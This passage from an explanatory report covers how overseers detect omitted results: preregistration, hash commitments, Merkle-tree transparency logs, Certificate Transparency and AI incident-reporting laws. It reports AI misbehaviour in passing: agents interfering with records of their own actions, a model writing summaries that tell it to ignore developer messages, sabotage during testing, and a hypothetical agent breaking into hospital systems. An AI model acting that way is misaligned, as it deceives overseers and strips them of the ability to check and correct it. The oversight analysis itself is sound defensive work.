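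All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered in advance. Registration is an appealing explanation for the difference in their results, partly because 12 of the later trials found significant benefits on other cardiovascular outcomes. Without a registered plan, the researchers could have presented one of those benefits as the main result.

But registration and the date changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Ordinary care for heart disease also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out two other explanations, since the proportion of trials using a placebo had not changed and industry sponsorship was unrelated to the chance of a positive result.

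Results can also shift over time with no new registration rule. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* examined 35 fertility trials in four leading medical journals, all published well after 2005. The main result was non-significant in 3 of 5 trials from 2010–2015 and in 9 of 12 from 2021–2025. Over the same period, the share of trials with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. These are very few trials, but they show how trial design can change alongside results.

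Registered reports go further than registration. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish the study whatever the results. This removes the journal's reason to reject a disappointing result and much of the researchers' reason to hide one.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. However, researchers chose the format themselves, and they may have chosen registered reports for ideas they doubted. More than half of the registered reports were replications, often of findings that people already questioned. Among the 30 that were not replications, the first hypothesis was still supported in only 50%.

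The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in those articles had been true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only about 80% of the studies would have succeeded. Selective reporting of some kind is the most likely reason for the excess, though the comparison cannot show how much of it registered reports would remove.

### How registration fails

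A sponsor can register a trial after seeing some of the data. The overseer can catch this by comparing the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled. The sponsor supplies the enrolment date, so it is worth checking against the ethics approval or the recruitment dates in the published paper. US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first enrolment, which does little harm in a trial that lasts two years.

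Vague plans make selective omission harder to detect. If a registry entry lists only "depression" as the main outcome, and the researchers used three scales at four visits and could report either the average change or the share of patients who improved, they had 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible main outcomes. A useful plan specifies the scale, the visit and the calculation. The overseer can test a plan by asking whether two people, each using it independently, would calculate the same number. If they wouldn't, a match between the plan and the paper is only weak evidence that the researchers didn't pick the outcome after seeing the results.

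Even a precise plan only helps if someone compares it with the report. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 psychology studies that had earned a journal's badge for preregistration. Only two had followed their plans completely. One study disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. As with outcome switching in medical trials, a deviation may be sensible, but readers need to know about it. A badge shows that a plan exists but isn't evidence that the researchers followed it.

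Someone can also register many studies and report only one. With 20 registered trials of a useless drug, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is about 64%. The published trial would match its plan, so to find the other 19, the overseer has to search the registry by sponsor, drug and investigator instead of looking up only the registration number printed in the paper. This works on ClinicalTrials.gov because its entries are public. The Open Science Framework, a registry popular with psychologists, lets researchers keep a plan private for up to four years, and outsiders can't include it in their count during that time.

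### A registry for AI evaluations

Here is what an entry might contain for a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with a fingerprint of its files |
| Test | 200 laboratory questions, held by an outside group |
| Main measure | Share of questions answered correctly |
| Danger threshold | 60%, whatever human experts score |
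| Conditions | Safeguards off, web search on, five attempts per question |
| Runs | 10, excluding a run only if the server fails before the first answer |
| Results due | On the model's release, or in six months if that comes first |
| Status | Planned, completed, abandoned or withheld, with a reason |

The due date and the status field would rule out several innocent explanations for a gap. Results would still be due if the company cancelled the model, and a broken test would be listed as abandoned instead of disappearing.

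AI developers have no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov, but researchers have tried parts of the idea. In 2020 and 2021, workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed proposals before researchers ran the experiments. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman and colleagues (2023) proposed a short template and tried it with machine-learning researchers. More recently, in AI safety, Theodoro registered a plan for measuring unlogged agent actions.

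*Evaluation Cards* includes preregistration in its framework for reporting AI evaluations. But its platform covers only items likely to appear in published documents, so it leaves pre-test commitments to separate registration systems.

A company can more easily run an AI test in secret before registering it than it can a drug trial. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, so it would be hard to hide. With an AI test, the company can run it in an afternoon, see the score, register a plan that suits the score, and run the test again. Allowing a 21-day grace period for registration would make registration almost useless. The best protection is for an outside group to hold the test questions and release them only after the company has filed its plan. Where that is impractical, the overseer could compare the registration time with computing records, although the company may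 control those too.

### Committing to a secret plan

Publishing a full plan could reveal dangerous details or let test questions leak into a model's training data. A company can instead publish a hash of the plan, which is a short string calculated from the file with a public formula. With the widely used SHA-256 formula, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to recover an unknown plan from its hash or to find a second plan with the same hash.

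The company files a hash of its test plan with a registry, which records the date, and then runs the test. Later it gives the plan to the overseer, who calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the plan has not changed since the company filed the hash. The company can show the plan to a government institute without ever publishing it, and the public can still see that a plan exists.

Outsiders may be able to work out a short plan from its hash. Suppose they can guess all of its wording except the danger threshold, which must be a whole percentage from 0 to 100. They could hash all 101 versions and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and must keep the string to hand over with the plan.

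A hash cannot show that the company had only one plan. The company could file hashes of ten plans with different thresholds and later reveal only one that its model had passed. The registry should therefore attach each hash to a numbered entry for a named model and require the company to reveal the plan behind every hash by a fixed date, at least to an independent party. A Merkle tree can combine the hashes for a long list of tests into one.

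### The objection that AI testing is exploratory and fast

Developers can reasonably object that much safety testing has no plan to register. A tester tries a strange prompt, notices something odd and follows it up, perhaps on a version of the model that will be gone by next week. If a company ran 5,000 tests a year and each took half an hour to register, registration would take 2,500 hours a year. It might also discourage testers from trying things.

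Most exploratory work can stay unregistered. Only the tests a company relies on to decide whether a model is safe to release need a plan, and there are far fewer of them. When exploration turns up something worrying, the team can register a follow-up with fresh questions. For routine tests, software could file an entry automatically at the start of each run, since it already has the model's name and the settings. This would at least create a list of runs, although staff could keep runs off it by using other software.

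Preregistered plans can change. A team that discovers a better way to elicit an ability should use it and file a dated amendment explaining why, because requiring testers to stick to a weaker method would make the test worse, even if it kept the record tidier.

Drug trials are an imperfect model because a drug company usually hopes to find an effect, while an AI company usually hopes to find no danger, and a small or half-hearted test is more likely to find none. If a model sabotages its task 2% of the time, 50 runs have a 36% chance of missing the behaviour, compared with less than 2% for 200 runs. A registered plan for a safety test therefore has to justify the number of runs and the effort put into elicitation, as well as name the main measure. If an unplanned test shows the model sabotaging its work even once, the company should report it without waiting for a registered test to measure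 how often it happens.

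## Transparency logs and what they can prove

Filing a hash of a test plan stops a company from quietly changing the plan. A transparency log, a public list that its operator can only add to, extends this protection to a whole list of records. It is designed so that outsiders can detect any change or removal. The best-known example covers the certificates that identify websites.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

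The simplest way to protect a list is a hash chain. The operator hashes entry 1, hashes the result together with entry 2, hashes that result together with entry 3, and so on:

*h*(*n*) = hash(*h*(*n* − 1), entry *n*).

An overseer who saves the latest hash can later ask for all the entries and repeat the calculation. If the operator has changed, removed or reordered any of them, the result will not match the saved hash. This check also catches removals from the end of the list, which serial numbers miss.

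The trouble with a chain is that checking it takes so long. To confirm that entry 3 is in a chain of a billion entries, the overseer has to hash nearly all of them. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs:

```
                      root
                /              \
           ABCD                  EFGH
          /    \                /    \
        AB      CD            EF      GH
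       /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
      A    B  C    D        E    F  G    H
      |    |  |    |        |    |  |    |
      1    2  3    4        5    6  7    8
```

A is the hash of entry 1, B is the hash of entry 2, and AB is the hash of A and B together. The pairing continues up to a single hash, the root. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

**Inclusion proofs.** Suppose the overseer has the root and a copy of entry 3, and wants to know whether the entry is in the log. The operator sends three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The overseer then calculates:

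1. C = hash(entry 3)
2. CD = hash(C, D)
3. ABCD = hash(AB, CD)
4. root = hash(ABCD, EFGH)

If the answer matches the root the overseer already has, entry 3 is in the tree. To fake a proof for a missing entry, the operator would need to find different inputs that produce the same hash, which is impractical with a good hash function.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion, a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is less than a kilobyte.

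**Consistency proofs.** Now suppose the overseer saved the root when the log had only six entries. That old root was hash(ABCD, EF). To prove that the eight-entry log still contains the same six entries, the operator sends ABCD, EF and GH. The overseer uses ABCD and EF to recalculate the old root, then uses all three hashes to calculate the new one:

new root = hash(ABCD, hash(EF, GH)).

If both roots match, the first six entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered entry 2, the old root would require the original value of ABCD and the new root would require a different one, so no single value could satisfy both. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

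The overseer does not have to store the entries, but someone outside the operator's control must have saved the old root. Otherwise the operator could rebuild the whole tree without an embarrassing entry. If an outsider had regularly received roots for the agents' message board in the OpenAI case, the investigators could have tested whether anyone had deleted messages, instead of arguing that deletion was unlikely.

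### Certificate Transparency

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, which links the site's name to its encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate. If an authority issues one to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate the site. McPherrin (2025) explains in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that before 2013, an attacker could use such a certificate against a small number of people without anyone else finding out.

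A team led by Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) set out the original design in *Certificate Transparency*, the internet standard also known as RFC 6962. It works like this:

1. The authority sends an advance copy of the certificate, called a precertificate, to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed and dated promise to add it, traditionally within 24 hours.
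3. The authority includes these promises in the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the promises and rejects the certificate if there are too few.
5. Monitors, run by website owners or security firms, download the new entries and look for certificates that the owners did not request.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. In both cases, the logs must have at least two different operators among them. Mozilla has similar rules for Firefox. An attacker would therefore need help from at least two operators to keep a certificate hidden. This protection matters because most log operators are also certificate authorities, according to McPherrin.

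The logs do not check whether the right person asked for a certificate, so they depend on monitors to notice problems. In a 2026 attack, hackers compromised the registries that run the .gh, .sl and .as domains (Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa) and obtained certificates for several Google domains and other organisations' domains. The authorities that issued the certificates had apparently done nothing wrong. According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), Chrome's security team used the logs to find and block the certificates the hackers had obtained for other organisations' domains.

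### Split views

A dishonest operator can get around the proofs by keeping two versions of the log. Suppose the first seven entries are the same in both, but entry 8 is a fraudulent certificate for a bank in one version and something harmless in the other. The operator shows the fraudulent version to the bank's customers and the harmless one to the bank. The operator can produce valid inclusion proofs for both versions, and both are consistent with the old seven-entry root.

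Comparing the two exposes the fraud, because the operator has signed different roots for a log of eight entries and cannot deny either signature. The comparison also works later, when the two versions have grown to, say, 10 and 12 entries, because they still disagree about entry 8 and the operator cannot produce a consistency proof between them. To hide the fraud, the operator has to keep the two audiences apart for as long as the log exists.

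The hard part is getting people to compare the roots they have seen. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues wrote that comparing roots would detect split views efficiently and so avoid blind trust in the logs. The successor standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162), instead tells readers to treat each log as a trusted third party, because it does not define a way for users to share roots. Browsers could ask for an inclusion proof each time they visit a site, but this would tell the log's operator which sites people were visiting.

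Google runs a monitor that tests whether logs contain the certificates they should and whether their trees are consistent, as Acer (2025) describes in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*. Independent witnesses could also check that each new root is consistent with the last one they saw before countersigning it. Browsers could then reject a root that lacked enough countersignatures, so an operator would need the witnesses' help to maintain two versions of a log.

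### The Symantec case

In September 2015, Google found a precertificate for google.com in the logs that it had neither requested nor authorised. Thawte, a brand of the certificate authority Symantec, had issued it on 14 September. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) explains that Chrome then required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, a premium type that included this one.

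Symantec published a report disclosing that it had issued 23 test certificates covering five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera, without the domain owners' knowledge. Wilson (2015) noted in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident* that the report followed an "exhaustive review".

According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google needed only the logs and a few minutes to find several questionable certificates that Symantec's first report had omitted. Symantec carried out another audit and announced on 12 October that it had found 164 more certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. The first report had therefore included less than 1% of the 2,645 certificates Symantec had now acknowledged.

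Most of these certificates were discovered through Symantec's second audit, not directly through the logs. Symantec did not have to log ordinary certificates, and Sleevi argues that logging them might have exposed the problem sooner. Google required all new Symantec certificates to support Certificate Transparency from 1 June 2016.

Nothing in Google's account suggests that Symantec left the certificates out deliberately. Google complained that the company could not work out the scale of its own problem. The logs were useful to an overseer whether or not the omission was deliberate, because Google could check the logged certificates against Symantec's report without first establishing why some were missing.

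### Recent changes to the logs

Certificate Transparency is now much larger than when it began. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, a commercial service, lists 84 active logs. Including older logs, the service holds 127.4 billion entries for 30.1 billion certificates, because each certificate usually appears in several logs.

This growth strained the original design. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt, which issues most of the world's publicly trusted certificates, decided to abandon it. Its logs cost nearly seven figures a year to run. People trying to download everything overloaded the databases, so operators imposed limits, which slowed down the monitors meant to catch bad certificates quickly.

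Newer logs store the tree as ordinary files of 256 entries or hashes each, which are much cheaper to copy and distribute. McPherrin cites an estimate of about $10,000 a year for one such log, though Let's Encrypt expected its own to cost more. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only this type of log as active.

Logs that use the new design also add a certificate before they return the signed promise. Under the old design, an operator could take 24 hours to add the certificate and then show monitors a root that was up to 24 hours old. Laurie and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore use a certificate for twice the permitted delay before monitors could see it.

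Google initially required every certificate to have a promise from at least one old-style log, partly in case the new software failed and partly to give monitors time to adapt. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this requirement after major monitors reported that they could read the new logs. Chrome's policy no longer includes it.

An append-only log can still become unavailable. In June 2026, a participant in the mailing-list thread *DigiCert* (2026) complained that some old logs downloaded too slowly for anyone to copy them between the closure announcement and the closure. DigiCert, the operator, postponed closing some of them and allowed faster downloads. Anyone with a saved root can detect that a later copy is incomplete, but cannot recover the missing entries from the root.

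### When does logging prevent omission?

If the company in the earlier example, which failed four of its 20 safety tests, enters only the 16 passes in a transparency log, every inclusion and consistency proof will succeed. The proofs only establish that the log still contains whatever the company entered, so they can't reveal the four failures it left out.

Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject the ones they don't log. To see how far this idea extends, suppose an item is worth *V* to its holder if logged, and making it public costs the holder *h*. If the holder keeps it out of the log, it is worth *U*. The holder has three choices:

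| Choice | Value to the holder |
|---|---|
| Log the item and use it | *V* − *h* |
| Use it without logging it | *U* |
| Give it up | 0 |

Using the item without logging it is the best choice when *U* > *V* − *h* and *U* > 0.

If *U* is positive, the holder will leave out any item for which *h* is greater than *V* − *U*. These are the items most damaging to reveal, and the ones the overseer wants to see. If *U* is zero or less, the holder gains nothing by using an item without logging it, however damaging the item is. A log therefore reliably prevents omission only where an unlogged item is useless to the holder.

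Unlogged certificates can still be useful to an attacker if even a few browsers accept them. Suppose a fraudulent certificate is worth $10,000 to an attacker, but having it appear in a log would cost the attacker $50,000. If every browser rejects unlogged certificates, the attacker gives up. But if 5% of the intended victims use browsers that don't check whether certificates are logged, an unlogged certificate is worth about $500, and the attacker uses it on them.

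Chrome stops requiring certificates to be logged if it has gone 70 days without a security update or a new list of approved logs. DigiCert let customers keep certificates out of the logs until 1 June 2026, according to its *Logging public TLS SSL certificates in to public CT logs*. This option suggests that unlogged certificates had some legitimate uses.

Enforcement is otherwise strict enough to catch honest mistakes. agwa.name's *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* reports that some certificates did not work on Apple devices because they relied on promises from logs that Apple did not yet accept.

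Penalties can also reduce *U*. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities to log each precertificate before issuing the corresponding certificate. An authority that breaks the policy risks losing Chrome's trust. But a penalty works only if someone could find the omission, which requires evidence from outside the log.

Google is also testing a design that would not need such a penalty. Today an authority can produce a certificate first and log it later, or never. In Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), the authority signs only the root of a public tree, and the website sends the browser a short proof that its certificate is in that tree. A website with an unlogged certificate would have no proof to send. Google plans to begin public use of these certificates in early 2027.

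### Ledgers, trials and AI tests

Few other records meet this condition without help:

| Item | What it is worth unlogged | Would a log prevent omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's invoice | The company keeps the goods either way and appears to owe less | No |
| Sale of an invoice to a lender | Nothing, if every lender insists on seeing it in the log | Yes, among those lenders |
| Start of a drug trial | Little, if regulators and journals reject unregistered trials | Mostly |
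| Disappointing trial result | The company can use what it learned and avoids the bad publicity | No |
| Failed AI safety test | The company learns what to fix and can release the model anyway | No |

Lenders could have used a shared log in a case like First Brands, which allegedly sold some invoices more than once. If each lender refused to pay until the sale was in the log, a second lender would see that someone else already owned the invoice. The log would not stop a company from entering a fake invoice, so lenders would still need to ask the customer whether the debt was real.

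In a drug trial, doctors could log a hash of each patient's form on the day they completed it. Researchers who later received the forms could then tell whether anyone had changed them and whether any were missing, as at least 1,000 pages were in Study 329. The log would not help them detect an adverse event that a doctor never wrote down.

Bad results are harder to protect than certificates because discarding a bad result is itself an omission. If a company discards a failed safety test, the public sees only the passes, whereas nobody gets hurt if an attacker discards a fraudulent certificate.

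An overseer can deal with this by requiring a log entry before each test starts, when the company does not yet know the result. If the regulator accepts a pass only when the test was logged in advance, the company has to log every test it might want to rely on. In the example, the log would list 20 tests and the report would include only 16 results, so the regulator could ask about the other four.

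As with preregistration, secret rehearsals are the weak point. The company could run all 20 tests privately, then log and repeat only the 16 the model passed. Having the regulator specify the tests or an outside group hold the questions would prevent this.

Transparency logs only work if someone can reject unlogged results. A handful of browser makers can make an unlogged certificate useless almost everywhere. Regulators or large customers could likewise reject unlogged AI safety tests, but a voluntary public log would give a company no reason to include its failures.

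### Verifying AI training and test records

Researchers have also looked for ways to check an AI developer's records against the model itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced "Proof-of-Training-Data", which is any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

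One method relies on models temporarily overfitting to their training data, which makes them do unusually well on passages they have recently seen. If the developer says it used a particular passage at a particular stage, the verifier can look for this effect in a copy of the model saved around that time. If the effect is missing, the developer may not have used the passage.

The paper also describes a way for the developer to commit in advance to a random seed, the number that determines random choices during training, such as the order of the data. Without that commitment, a developer could try many seeds and pick one that supported a false account of the training. In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack from research on a related idea called proof of learning.

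The overfitting test is better at exposing data that a developer falsely claims to have used than data it has left out. To find hidden data, the verifier needs a suspect passage to test. If a developer secretly trained a model on a private collection of hacking guides, a verifier who had never seen those guides could not use this test to discover them.

According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the procedure also requires the developer to know all the data before training starts. This limitation has become more important since 2023 because it rules out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and which developers now use heavily. Even a successful proof would cover only the model the developer presented, not any others the developer had trained.

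Software developers already use transparency logs to check what they download. McPherrin notes that the programming language Go has one for the contents of software packages. An AI company could similarly log a hash of each model's files. Customers could then check that they had all received the same model, and an outside evaluator could show that the version it tested was the version the company released. The log would not reveal a model that the company used only internally and never logged.

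Attested evaluation would protect the test result as well. The company runs the test inside a secure part of a processor, which signs a statement containing the score, the settings, and hashes of the model and the test. If the hardware is sound, the company cannot change the score afterwards or substitute a safer model without changing the statement. But it can run the test several times and publish only the statement with the best score, or try the test on ordinary hardware first.

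If the processor numbered its statements, a gap in the published numbers would reveal a withheld run. The company could still use a second processor and publish none of that processor's statements, so the overseer would need a list of the company's secure processors from the manufacturer or the cloud provider.

Even that list would not cover tests on ordinary hardware, or show whether the company had tried only half-heartedly to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. Records of AI agents' actions have a similar weakness when they are made. In the OpenAI case, some agents interfered with the recording itself, and a Merkle tree would have preserved their false entries along with the true ones.

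## Mandatory incident reporting

Instead of relying on voluntary logs, lawmakers can require incident reports, which notify an authority or the public that a defined kind of harm or failure has occurred. If the rule is badly designed, a company can comply with it and still leave out important facts.

### What a reporting rule has to settle

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers and copies 200 patients' records. If the law covers only deaths and injuries, the company doesn't have to report the break-in. If it covers "serious" incidents, the company's own lawyers are the first to judge whether this one qualifies. A rule that explicitly covered any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers would leave them much less discretion. Still, every definition leaves some incidents out. For example, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems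 for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, covers harms that AI causes but not attacks in which outsiders compromise the AI itself.

The rule also has to specify when the reporting period starts. If a break-in happens on 1 March, engineers have good evidence of it by 3 March, and lawyers decide on 2 April that it meets the legal definition, a 72-hour deadline could fall on 4 March, 6 March or 5 April, depending on which event starts the period. If the period starts with the lawyers' decision, a company can delay the deadline by taking longer to decide.

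Who receives the report affects whether anyone can check it. The hospital knows which files the agent opened, so it could spot a missing detail, but not if the report goes only to a regulator that keeps it confidential.

A reporting rule may require very little detail. A company could then comply by writing "An agent accessed an outside system during testing", which would be true and almost useless. If the rule includes specific questions, such as how many records the agent copied and what it did afterwards, the company has to answer, refuse or lie. The rule also needs to require updates, because early answers are often incomplete. For example, the company may know of one affected hospital on the second day and six by the twentieth.

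A company deciding whether to report an incident will compare the cost of reporting with the cost of getting caught hiding it. If the maximum fine is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding the incident costs at most $200,000 in expected fines. A company that expects $5 million of bad publicity from a report would save money by hiding the incident, even if the fine were tripled. Protecting companies that report promptly would lower the cost of reporting, and better outside evidence would make hiding an incident riskier.

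### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a system for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the space agency NASA has collected the reports instead, and it removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within 10 days can avoid the penalty for an unintentional violation, though the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

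NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary, but airlines must report accidents to a separate investigator. NASA cannot tell how many near misses pilots leave out, and it warns against using the number of reports to measure how often something happens. The system is good at revealing hazards but cannot show that a record is complete.

### Device reports the public could not see

Manufacturers of medical devices generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either. The 30 days start when any employee becomes aware of a reportable event, so a company can't gain time by keeping the news from its managers. The FDA publishes most of these reports in a database called MAUDE.

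From the late 1990s, the FDA allowed some manufacturers to submit summaries of familiar problems to a separate database that the public could not search. They still had to report each death individually. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. In 2016 alone, the hidden database received nearly 10,000 reports of surgical stapler malfunctions, while MAUDE, the public database, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions.

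The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released about 5.7 million old reports. Manufacturers had the FDA's permission to report this way, so using the programme was not itself a violation. The FDA had most of the evidence all along, but doctors and researchers outside the agency could not check how it was being used.

### Cruise's crash reports

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

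US rules required Cruise to report the crash to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, within a day and to update the report after 10 days. Both reports described the collision but left out the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met NHTSA on 3 October, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise staff played officials a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. The firm found that a poor internet connection had probably stopped some officials from seeing the video clearly.

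California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it footage that ended at the first stop. Cruise disputed this. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits 11 days later.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. A California utilities regulator collected another $112,500. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, far less than the cost of losing permission to operate.

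The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Whatever the motive, a general request for a description of the crash let Cruise leave out what the car did after the impact. A form that asked whether the car moved afterward would have made the omission much harder.

### What the AI laws require

California's rules are in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York has followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York's governor signed the final version of RAISE in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

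In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines set by a voluntary code of practice: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

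| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (Article 55 and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days from awareness |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
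| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, model's role, corrective action, root cause |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |
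| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York's law gives two starting points for the reporting period, joined by "or", so a developer might argue that the period starts with its own formal determination. The Illinois wording leaves less room for delay because it depends only on what the developer knows. In California, the period starts when a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", which might mean when it learns of the event or when it concludes that the event qualifies.

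The states ask for much less information than the EU does. A short description could be accurate and still end before the worst part, as Cruise's reports did. Under all three laws, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report" but does not have to. The European code requires updates and a root-cause analysis, as the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains. The code also requires companies to monitor the news, research papers and incident databases for cases involving their models, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents.

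Companies still have some control over the European timetable. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), an incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related risks. The final report is due 60 days after that, so a company could postpone it by leaving the incident unresolved, although it would have to submit an update every four weeks.

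Outsiders will have little chance to check what companies report to the states, because all three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials will instead publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A member of the public who learns of an incident may also report it, but cannot look up whether the developer already has.

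The state duties apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois penalties, and the same is true in California.

### Most of the 2026 incidents may not count

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It has to be one of the following:

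1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

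A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Stealing a model's weights is therefore not reportable under the first category until someone gets hurt. The incident in which the agent copied 200 hospital records would probably not qualify either. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that none of the AI breakouts reported by the end of November clearly met the states' definition.

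The fourth category is the most relevant to recent incidents because it doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. OpenAI disclosed that a model in its unreleased Astra family had written summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore developer messages. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company found 27 of these summaries. The model wrote them in training, not in a test designed to provoke this behavior. But OpenAI could argue that the instructions did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and under the state laws it would be the first to judge whether they did.

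The European definition is broader but still unclear. The AI Act covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists the theft of model weights and cyberattacks among its examples. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is only a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

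Experts disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the EU AI Act. Fischer and Presta argue that it may fall outside the Act because it caused none of the listed harms, and note that the Commission guidance that includes cybersecurity breaches is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

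The European Commission (2025) drafted more detailed guidelines for a different part of the Act, on reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems such as those used in medicine or hiring. These guidelines expressly exclude the Article 55 duty. The Commission has since published a reporting template for general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. A template helps a company describe an incident but not decide whether to report a borderline case.

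Other US laws fill only some of the gaps. Listed companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material, though they rarely mention AI incidents in their filings. Every state also has a law on notifying people whose personal data has leaked. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody has suffered harm, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

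### How companies reported in 2026

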